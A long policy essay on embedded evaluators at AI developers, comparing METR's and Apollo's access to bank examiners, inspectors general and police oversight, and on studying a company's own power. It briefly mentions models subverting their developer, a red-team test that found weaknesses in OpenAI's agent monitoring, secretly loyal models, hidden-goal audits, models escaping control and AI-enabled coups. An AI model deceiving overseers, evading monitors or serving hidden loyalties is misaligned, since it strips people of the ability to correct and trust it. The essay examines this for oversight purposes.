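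This rule has some justification, because an employee may be mistaken or have heard only a rumour. But it gives the company considerable power over testimony, which is often the only evidence of why managers made a decision. Apollo may also talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wanted to warn the assessors about a manager would therefore have to accept that the company would find out. Few are likely to try, after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October over information that went to outsiders.

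METR's work at OpenAI is less settled. OpenAI intends to let METR look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which is training that rewards a model for successful actions, and choose its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In mid-October METR had asked developers for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about the limits on access. Ideally, it also wanted the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

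Goodfire, the fourth assessor, will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily invited four capable organisations, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees about its own part, describing its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

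OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Narrow access can produce results. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Narrow access works when the evaluator knows what to attack, but it works less well for discovering a problem that nobody outside the company has thought of, which is the main reason to embed someone.

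### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A big bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the regulators put people in the building to notice dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. The US rules for national banks differ from its terms for METR in several ways:

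| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Federal law | A voluntary agreement |
| Questioning staff | Can examine officers under oath | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Obstruction | A crime, with up to five years in prison | At most a breach of contract |
| Lawyers' advice | The bank can share it and keep it secret from others | Off limits |
| Publication | Examination reports are confidential | METR publishes, subject to redactions |
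| Power to act | The regulator can order changes and impose fines | None |

If a bank locked out its examiners, the regulator could go to court and the bank's managers could go to prison. METR could complain publicly if Anthropic locked it out. That would hurt Anthropic, because it advertises its concern for safety, but METR couldn't regain access to the files.

Anthropic can't remove every barrier to sharing evidence by itself. A company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider may lose the right to withhold that advice from an opponent in court. Congress has exempted banks from this risk when they share documents with their regulators, but no such exemption covers documents shared with METR.

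METR compares favourably with bank supervisors on publication. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had access and some power to act, but they acted too slowly, and depositors didn't know how worried they were. Publishing even a summary might have frightened depositors into withdrawing their money sooner, which is why bank supervision is secret. AI developers don't face bank runs, so they have a weaker excuse for keeping an evaluator's conclusions confidential.

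Staffing is another difference. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. But a large team can still miss serious problems. In 2012 JPMorgan had about 110 resident staff from two regulators, according to the *New York Times*, and still lost more than $6 billion on trades in a London office that the regulators had barely watched. Six people who choose their questions well might do better than a hundred who look in the wrong place, though they would have to leave most of the company unexamined.

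The authorities can sometimes obtain an AI developer's records without its consent. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state's lawyers can now demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but only on matters relevant to the lawsuit. They can also do so only after the harm has happened, whereas examiners don't have to wait for harm or a lawsuit.

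### Whether the terms cover a company's own power

Neither company designed these terms for research on its own power. OpenAI's first assessments concern model alignment and safeguards. Apollo, for example, will check whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI during internal use. The records Apollo needs may also show which employees ran those models and with what safeguards, but its task is to investigate the models. Even if Apollo noticed something worrying about the employees, OpenAI could probably redact the details as confidential.

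Anthropic's terms for METR are somewhat broader, because METR can publish on the company's "practices" as well as its risks. Insiders' control over the models fits fairly well within that scope. Someone with a risk assessor's access could plausibly find out how many people can run an unreleased model, whether anyone monitors them and what happens when an executive asks for an exception. Nothing in the announced terms would stop METR from publishing the answers, except for details that could help a thief.

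Influence on users and governments is harder to study under the same terms. Evaluators could run the persuasion experiment on a public model, but they would need customer data to learn what happens in real conversations, and Anthropic excludes that data. They would need the policy team's files to study lobbying, but a risk assessor probably can't open those, and the company could withhold some of them as legal advice.

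An investigation of market position has the same problem with customer data, because the contracts that would show how hard it is for a hospital to leave also belong to the hospital. The redaction rules are a problem too. Anthropic regards details of its computing power as a trade secret. Withholding them is understandable in a report on model safety, where the exact figure seldom matters, but it would remove the main finding from a report on the company's share of the world's computing capacity.

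A developer could solve most of these problems without giving outsiders access to everything. For customer data, it could follow Meta's election research, in which company staff ran outside researchers' code on the raw records and the researchers saw only totals. It should also give an independent technician the right, which Meta's project lacked, to rerun a random sample of the analyses and see a list of every change to the product during the study. For lobbying, it could hand over meeting records and the positions it put to officials, but withhold its lawyers' advice.

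Redactions need a different rule for this kind of research. The company could replace a sensitive number with a range but never remove it, so readers might learn that the company controls between 15% and 20% of a resource. It would have 30 days to propose such changes, after which the investigator could publish the original text. If the two sides disagreed, someone who had no stake in the company and had read the full version would decide how wide the range should be.

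## What happens after a finding

A developer can let an investigator publish every figure and still do nothing about them. Depending on the rules, a finding can create up to four duties for the organisation:

- Reply. It must answer the finding, usually by a deadline.
- Explain a refusal. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons.
- Carry out the recommendation, whether or not it agrees.
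- Accept a penalty, such as a fine, or discipline for the people responsible.

Most investigators can demand a reply. Very few can make anyone act.

| Who made the finding | Reply | Explain a refusal | Carry it out | Accept a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Yes, within six months | Yes, to Congress | No | Only if the agency or a court imposes one |
| Internal audit | Yes, usually as a plan of action | To the board, if the risk is serious | Only if the board insists | No |
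| New York's civilian police board | Yes | Yes, in writing | No | Only if the police commissioner agrees |
| Oversight Board, on a single post | Not applicable | Only if compliance might break the law | Yes, within seven days | No |
| Oversight Board, on policy | Yes, within 60 days | In its public reply | No | No |

### Meta's replies to the Oversight Board

Meta must obey the Board's rulings on single posts, but doing so requires little of the company. The Board's policy recommendations could change much more, though Meta is free to ignore them. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the Board issued over 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75% of them, a high rate for optional advice.

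The 75% figure is less impressive given how the Board counts. Meta reports what it has done, and the Board then gives each recommendation a status. Some statuses mean that published information demonstrates full or partial implementation. Others mean that Meta has reported progress, or that it claims to have done the work (or to have been doing it already) but has published nothing to demonstrate it. The Board has often combined several statuses in its public totals, so it's safer to read the 75% as the share of recommendations on which Meta did something.

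The rate also counts a clearer definition in the rulebook the same as a penalty for a head of government. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence in a speech streamed on Facebook. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, which it was required to do, but refused to suspend the accounts.

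Meta accepted, at least in part, 26 of the Oversight Board's 32 recommendations on cross-check, its programme of extra review for prominent users. But it refused to publicly mark the accounts of politicians and business partners who benefited. Marking them would have let outsiders see whom the programme protected.

These two cases suggest that Meta is less likely to adopt costly recommendations. They don't establish it, because the Board has also won some substantial changes, including a new approach to labelling AI-generated content in 2024. A fair test would have outsiders score each recommendation for cost and importance before learning how Meta responded.

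### Police commissioners who overrule findings

In New York, the Civilian Complaint Review Board investigates complaints and recommends discipline, but the police commissioner decides. Since voters amended the city's charter in 2019, the commissioner has had to explain in writing any departure from the board's recommendation. In 2022, Commissioner Keechant Sewell rejected more than half of the board's recommendations, the *New York Times* reported. The department said she rejected many of them because the board had sent the cases too close to the 18-month legal deadline for discipline.

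For the most serious complaints, the board's own lawyers prosecute the officer before a police department judge, but the commissioner can take a case away from them before the trial. ProPublica reported in June 2024 that Edward Caban, Sewell's successor, had done this for 54 officers in about a year, compared with eight in Sewell's first year. Caban imposed no discipline in about 40% of the cases he took. That September, ProPublica reported that the department had closed more than 500 of the board's cases during the year without reviewing the evidence, again because of the deadline. The board's investigations are slow, and the shortage of time is a real problem. But it's also a convenient reason, because it lets the department reject a case without disputing any of the facts.

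The commissioner can also overrule the department's own judge. In August 2025 Commissioner Jessica Tisch cleared Lieutenant Jonathan Rivera, who had shot and killed Allan Feliz during a traffic stop in 2019. The judge had recommended firing Rivera. Tisch accepted that Rivera had feared for a colleague's life. She may have been right about that, but unlike the judge, she hadn't heard the witnesses.

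Commissioners still overrule the board even though they must explain why. The requirement has made it easier to count how often they do this, and perhaps easier to campaign against it. As a candidate for mayor in 2025, Zohran Mamdani wanted the board's decisions to be final.

### Inspectors general and their open recommendations

Federal law gives an agency six months to decide what to do about an inspector general's recommendation and a year to finish doing it. If the agency misses the second deadline, the inspector general keeps listing the recommendation in reports to Congress. Since 2019, agencies have also had to list recommendations open for more than a year in the documents supporting their budget requests, and to justify any they have decided not to implement. Congress can therefore see what an agency hasn't done when considering its request for money.

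Even so, the backlog is large. In 2016, a Senate committee's staff collected figures from inspectors general across the government and counted about 15,000 open recommendations, with potential savings of about $87 billion. The Defense Department's inspector general alone reported 1,298 open recommendations in March 2017, worth up to $33.6 billion, and 1,558 a year later, worth up to $2.3 billion. The number rose by a fifth while their potential value fell by more than 90%, so a count of open recommendations is a poor measure of how much they matter.

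An open recommendation hasn't necessarily been rejected. An agency may have agreed to replace a computer system but need four years to do it. Inspectors general also estimate the savings from their own recommendations, and have some reason to estimate high. The age of open recommendations is probably a better measure than their number. An agency that accepted a recommendation eight years ago and still hasn't carried it out has more or less refused it without saying so.

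### Why management keeps the final decision

Investigators who could order changes would then have to audit their own decisions, as GAO's standards recognise. For example, if an outside evaluator chose an AI developer's system for monitoring its models, a bad result in the next audit would be the evaluator's own failure. The monitoring team could also stop using its own judgement and simply do what the evaluator had asked for.

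Investigators also tend to see only one side of a decision. An auditor who finds that 40 engineers can access an unreleased model will want to reduce that number, but isn't responsible for the repairs that will take longer when only five people can make them. Managers also can't be blamed for a decision that none of them made.

These are good reasons not to let investigators run the remedy, but weaker reasons for leaving the decision to the manager whom the finding criticises. The professional standards for internal audit sensibly require chief auditors to go to the board if they think management has accepted too much risk and can't settle the matter with the executives. This keeps the executives from having the final say without making the auditor responsible for resolving the risk. New York has no equivalent step, since the police commissioner both runs the force and decides whether its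 officers did wrong.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best-documented case of an AI developer receiving an unwelcome finding began with Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to settle the matter, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

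METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized how Anthropic surveyed its employees. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which meant any probability below 50%, so sixteen people who each saw a 49% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who saw none. Anthropic also told employees in the first line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and a table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Five employees gave more worrying answers at first. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly.

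METR also disputed Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate AI research. If AI ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up dramatically. Of the five main claims METR assessed, this step from "no full automation" to "low risk" was the only one it was unsure about. It agreed with the other four, including the conclusion, but mostly because of evidence from elsewhere, namely its own tests and months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

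METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March and finished two versions of the review on 27 April. One covered the report as it stood, and the other anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR dropped two objections from the second version because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the survey question. All four of METR's significant objections to the reasoning stayed, as did its verdict that the evidence was inadequate. The corrections METR expected were quick edits to the text, while a better survey would have taken longer and might have produced an answer that Anthropic didn't like.

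The review was also somewhat out of date when it came out on 8 May. It didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, and Anthropic had had models of that class since February, according to a statement by Dario Amodei that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A police force can still achieve something by disciplining an officer two years after an incident, but a developer that takes three months to answer a criticism of one model may already be using the next one.

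Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the threshold is now the point at which AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one year. That is much closer to what worried METR in the spring. METR may have influenced the change, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

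The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when it came out, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed two sections of it anyway, on quite different terms:

| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, on automated research | The February report, extra internal documents and answers to questions | Could veto or redact, did neither | Risk very low, but the report's evidence inadequate |
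| October, on misaligned models | Only the internal version of the August report | Could veto or redact, did neither | METR changed some wording and no conclusions after Anthropic's comments |
| November, on automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact anything non-public | Risk low, but warning threshold plausibly crossed |

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic engaged them before announcing its new terms for evaluators. For the November review, METR's staff had about 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and interviewed around 15 employees. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it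 plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In August, Anthropic told the public that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez. So the statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

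METR's greater access did not give outsiders more evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can't press a company very hard on a finding they can't check. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, thinks the published test scores fit a speed-up of only about 1.4, since Mythos came from a much bigger training run and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously, but Ord can't examine that evidence.

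Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its own policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic had no duty to say any of this, and its response was better than many inspectors general get.

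Anthropic then conceded the main point, Rodriguez reports. In a filing for its stock market listing, it said that it had crossed its own line and was evaluating the implications. METR's finding may have prompted this, but a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face expensive lawsuits, so Anthropic's lawyers had a strong reason to be frank whatever METR wrote. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to have much stronger protection against theft, and monitoring of everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time it reaches the line. Saying that it is evaluating the implications is a reply, but doesn't yet commit the company to carrying out any of those measures.

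### What the law adds

Anthropic set the threshold, decides whether it has been crossed and can change the consequences. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complains that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility.

California's Senate Bill 53 makes such promises partly binding. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if they don't follow it. The rule is unusual because it makes a company's own words a legal duty. The company can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" that is separate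 from its main policy and, in Calvin's view, weaker, with no binding provisions on models that it uses internally. If he is right, a developer could break a promise in its main policy without breaking the law. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation is also very small for a company that plans to spend $1 billion on evaluators.

Senate Bill 53 comes close to addressing insiders' power when it requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased models against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. An investigator could use this to ask who can copy a model. But the rule covers only unauthorised people, and a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model might have all the authorisation he needed. The Act has no requirements on market position or lobbying.

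In the yearly audits that Illinois' SB 315 requires, the auditor can check strictly whether a developer meets its duties under that statute, but has no reason to examine anything else. A developer could therefore pass every year while gaining more power over hospitals and ministries.

Developers also have some influence over the duties they will face. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill, since leaked, that Mowshowitz describes as a variation on the proposed FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden a good deal of state law, and he doubts that passing it would clearly have been better than passing nothing. Calvin thought it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a company's AI systems. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Whatever the draft's merits, a company that helps write the law it will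 be audited under has a kind of power that none of these audits is designed to measure.

European law comes closer to covering this subject. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", which includes the risk that a model distorts the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. They send their reports to the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover under the AI Act. The requirement covers a model's effects on people's opinions, so it would include much of the research on influence over users, but it doesn't cover the company's lobbying.

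The strongest rule on replies is in the European Union's Digital Services Act and applies to very large platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They must pay for a yearly independent audit that covers how they handle risks to elections and public debate. If the auditor isn't fully satisfied, the platform has one month to adopt a written plan for carrying out the recommendations, or to justify each refusal and describe what it will do instead. Regulators receive the audit and the plan, and the platform must publish both within three months. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

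Under this arrangement, management still decides what to do about a finding, so the auditor never has to audit its own remedy. But an executive can't let a recommendation sit for eight years, or quietly fix the wording and leave the rest. An AI developer could adopt the one-month rule now by putting it in its contracts with evaluators, and could send each refusal to a regulator along with the evidence it redacted from the public version. Only a law could give the regulator the power to fine the developer.

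## Why research on a company's own power is a harder case

A deadline for replying to an auditor works well when the directors aren't the subject of the finding and everyone can see how to fix the problem. If an auditor finds that one person has been approving large payments alone, the board can require a second signature. A deadline works less well when the finding is that the company has too much influence over a government, because the directors share in that influence and may honestly disagree that it is excessive.

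Anyone who thinks that a developer can credibly study its own power has to argue roughly as follows:

1. Findings are credible when the investigated party doesn't control the investigator.
2. A company can put that control beyond the investigated party's reach.
3. Investigators can judge the subject by a known standard.
4. Therefore a developer can credibly study its own power.

The third premise is necessary because readers usually can't repeat an investigation. If they know the standard, they can at least check whether the evidence supports the verdict. Otherwise they have to trust the investigator's judgement, which can be poor even if the investigator is independent.

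The first premise is slightly too strong. Wells Fargo's chief auditor reported to the board and still missed the cause of the unauthorised accounts. Investigators need freedom from control, but they also need skill and access to the records. A developer could provide both, so this premise is easy to fix. The other two premises have more serious problems.

### Directors, founders and investors

An audit committee works well when managers are the suspects. WorldCom's directors had selfish reasons to act on Cynthia Cooper's evidence, because ignoring it could have led to lawsuits and damaged their reputations.

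Suppose a developer's researchers report that hospitals would need two years to replace its model. Nobody has deceived the directors or stolen anything. The finding is good news for the shareholders, to whom the directors have duties, but it could hurt them if a competition authority read it. An honest director could therefore conclude that the finding should stay private.

Founders and investors have similar reasons to keep such research private, and some investors would be among those studied. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 reorganisation and sells it computing power, so a serious study of OpenAI's market position would have to examine Microsoft's as well.

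The second premise therefore holds for a vice-president, is doubtful for a chief executive, and is weakest for the people who own or control the company. Owners can bind themselves in advance, as Meta did with the Oversight Board's trust, but only if they choose to, and they write the terms. A body without shares, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, has less to lose from an unwelcome finding, but it appoints directors and so holds some of the power in question. Stix and colleagues favour an outside board to oversee how a developer uses its own models. They concede that such a board can fail if others can overrule or disband it, citing OpenAI's former board.

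### The government as an interested reader

If nobody inside the company is detached enough, sending the findings to the government may not solve the problem, because a government may buy the company's models, regulate it, or want it to beat foreign rivals.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, examines part of this problem in *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, which is about models that someone has secretly trained to favour a particular person or organisation. Officials in every branch of the US government use the same few models to research and draft, so a slight bias could affect many decisions. The bodies best placed to test for such bias, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, belong to the executive branch. They have strong reason to catch a model that favours its developer, but much less reason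 to look for one that favours the president or a cabinet secretary.

Developers also depend on the executive branch for contracts, export licences for chips, security approvals and decisions in competition cases. FAI argues that officials therefore wouldn't have to order anything, because companies learn to anticipate what their regulators want. As a precedent for open pressure, it cites the Biden administration's demands that social media platforms remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

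FAI argues from incentives and gives no example of a model that secretly favours an official. Its claim that only the executive branch is positioned to evaluate the leading models also looks too strong now that METR has employee-level access at Anthropic, although METR's announced work there concerns the company's risks. Still, FAI seems right about which findings an agency would welcome.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a government customer can openly apply. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. After talks failed, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had the department designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let it bar the company's products from its own work and its contractors'. A California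 judge called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld another by two votes to one. The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the appeals court found this fear reasonable. But if a researcher at a developer in a similar dispute finds that the military would struggle without her employer's model, officials could use her report as a reason to get rid of it. A researcher at a company on good terms with the Pentagon has the opposite difficulty, because neither the company nor the Pentagon wants to hear that they have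 become too close.

Some proposals for oversight would bring developers and government closer. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers could show selected agencies what their internal models can do, and receive secure energy supplies, physical protection for datacentres or faster permits in return. This might persuade companies to disclose more, which would be valuable. But an agency that has supplied a developer's electricity and guards has a stake in the developer's success. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early warning system for the whole industry, addresses the related danger that the state might abuse its power to demand reports. It proposes safeguards including oversight boards, limits on what officials may use the information for, and expiry dates for the powers.

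FAI wants Congress to put an evaluator in GAO or a similarly insulated body. The evaluator would test the models that officials use and report to Congress. In a newsletter version of the argument, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman mention reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995. GAO looks like the better choice because the president can't dismiss its head, the comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term.

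Congress has its own interests, however. The president's party often controls it, and it did little when Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. AI companies and their investors also spend money on congressional elections. A congressional evaluator would be a useful check on the executive branch, but shouldn't be the only reader of a report on how AI companies influence legislators.

### Power without a broken rule

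WorldCom broke accounting rules, and a police officer who beats a handcuffed man breaks the law. In both cases investigators may struggle to establish the facts, but they know what counts as a violation.

A developer can have a great deal of power without breaking any rule. US law lets a company hold a monopoly won with a better product, and prohibits only certain ways of gaining or keeping one. No law limits how many ministries may rely on the same model. Nobody has settled whether it is trivial or alarming if people who discuss a bill with a chatbot move two percentage points towards the developer's position. The answer may depend on whether the chatbot has ten thousand users or a hundred million.

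Even where a legal standard exists, a lot depends on which one applies. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two courts in Anthropic's case considered the same facts and record under different statutes. The California case turned on a statute about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. The appeals court applied a statute that covers manipulation by "any person", and decided that it didn't require hostile intent by the supplier. It distinguished the California ruling without rejecting it. Both courts could be right, and an in-house researcher asking whether Anthropic posed a risk to its customer would get a different answer from each definition.

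Estimates of the most extreme danger are even less settled. Forethought, a research organisation, has asked developers to assess how likely it is that someone will use AI to stage a coup. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on the subject, put the chance of this happening in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". A developer could publish 0.1% with just as much justification, and nobody could prove it wrong.

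Some kinds of power have a published measure. The European Union's Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets several size thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that meets them must tell the European Commission within two months. The Act therefore requires companies to report on their own power, which is feasible because they only have to count and don't have to judge whether they are too powerful.

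### Several readers, fixed criteria and replication

A company that investigates itself can at least partly answer these objections by changing who reads the findings, when it sets its criteria and who else does the work.

A developer could send the full report on the same day to readers with different interests, such as a competition authority, legislators from the main parties, a customers' association and a foreign regulator. Each has a bias, but the company could bury the report only if all of them stayed quiet. Readers who share a bias add less protection. Three agencies of one government may all want the national champion to succeed, so the list includes a foreign regulator.

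Having more readers also increases the risk of leaks. Stix and colleagues would tell the public little about unreleased models, partly because they fear that disclosure would intensify the race between companies. That worry is reasonable for a model's capabilities or the methods behind it, but much weaker for a study of lobbying or of hospitals' contracts, which wouldn't help a rival build anything.

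Critics can dispute criteria that the company publishes in advance, although those criteria can't supply a standard where society has none. For example, the company might announce that it will treat dependence as a problem if more than a quarter of its public customers would need over six months to replace it. Critics who find that threshold far too lenient can publish their own, and readers can later compare the result with both thresholds.

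Replication by outsiders is the best of the three replies, but it works better for some studies than for others. A university can repeat a persuasion experiment on a public model and pay only for the volunteers. Checking a model for hidden loyalties is much harder. FAI describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only ask it questions failed.

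Davidson suggests that two companies could train their systems separately and have each company's AI audit the other's. The companies would have the necessary skills and a motive to find flaws in their rival. But they would be bad at auditing the power of the industry, since both benefit from it, and competition law limits what rivals can tell each other about customers and prices.

With all three replies in place, a developer could contribute credibly to research on its own power, but it still couldn't expect anyone to treat its conclusions as final.

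### What Forethought and Apollo Research ask of developers

Two reports from April 2025 make the most detailed requests of developers on this subject. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* examines how one person or a small group might use AI far more capable than that of 2025 to seize a country illegally. It warns that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always needed, that models could have hidden loyalties, and that a few people could keep the best systems to themselves. Apollo Research's report on internal deployment (Stix et al.) covers the dangers of models escaping human control and of hidden concentrations of power.

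Several of their requests are audits, because someone can state in advance what would count as passing. Others are proposed rules, or questions that no test could settle.

| Request | Made by | What kind of task it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against helping with a coup, in the document that describes how models should behave and in government contracts | Forethought | A rule to adopt, after which outsiders can test whether models follow it |
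| Checks for hidden loyalties, ideally by outsiders who can see the model's internals, training data and code | Forethought | An audit |
| Security that holds even against senior executives, with logs and approval by several people | Forethought | A control to build and then audit |
| Staged attempts to get past all the safeguards together | Forethought | An audit |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model internally | Stix and colleagues | An audit against thresholds set in advance |
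| A policy on who may use which internal model, and for what | Stix and colleagues | A rule to adopt, after which auditors can check the logs |
| An estimate of how large the risk of a coup is, with a redacted version for the public | Forethought | Open research |
| Wider access to powerful models, and more people with a say over them | Forethought | A transfer of power, with nothing to investigate |
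| Emergency plans written jointly with governments | Stix and colleagues | Planning |

The reports differ most on who should receive the results. Forethought wants sensitive information to reach many employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. Where possible, it would add academics, journalists and allied countries. Stix and colleagues mostly name staff with clearance and selected government agencies. Forethought's list is better for a report on a company's own power because it doesn't rely on one government's goodwill.

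Stix and colleagues also give their overseeing board too many jobs. It would decide whether staff may use a new model, write the policy on who gets access, and then review whether the policy is working. Under GAO's standards, someone else would have to review the policy.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It hopes removing them will be harder if the company has justified them well and they reduce productivity only slightly. That seems plausible for an access log, which most engineers barely notice, but less so for a rule that makes them wait for three approvals. If a company won't give outside auditors full access, Forethought would accept a compromise in which an internal team sees everything and the outsiders see less. That team would be a poor substitute for outside auditors if it reported to the executives it was checking.

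Neither report recommends studying the company's lobbying or its customers' dependence on it. This is understandable, since the reports are about coups and loss of control, but a developer could follow both reports' recommendations and leave most of its lawful power unexamined.

### Two questions at an invented developer

Suppose a developer called Merrow has 3,000 employees and a founder who controls most of the votes. It sells its model to the public and to its home country's government. Its research unit wants to find out whether any executive can change the model's instructions without leaving a record that outsiders can check. It also wants to find out how much the government depends on Merrow and what leverage that gives the company.

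| Control | Changes to the model's instructions | The government's dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A yearly audit, plus surprise checks that the auditor can start unasked | A broad shared question, to which each research team can add its own |
| Appointment | A chief auditor whom only an outside arbitrator can dismiss | Merrow, a university and the legislature's audit office each choose their own team |
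| Reporting line | A board committee and a regulator, on the same day | The public, with full versions for legislators of all the main parties |
| Money | Three years' budget in a trust | A separate funder for each team |
| Ties | No auditor who has worked on the instructions in the past year | Each team publishes its members' shares, past jobs and contracts |
| Access | The complete log, the live system and permission to test it | Merrow's usage records, the ministries' contracts and interviews on both sides |
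| Publication | Pass or fail within 30 days, without details that would help an attacker | Separate reports, with data that the other teams can reanalyse |
| Response | A repair by a fixed date, then a second test | A public reply from Merrow, and decisions by the legislature |

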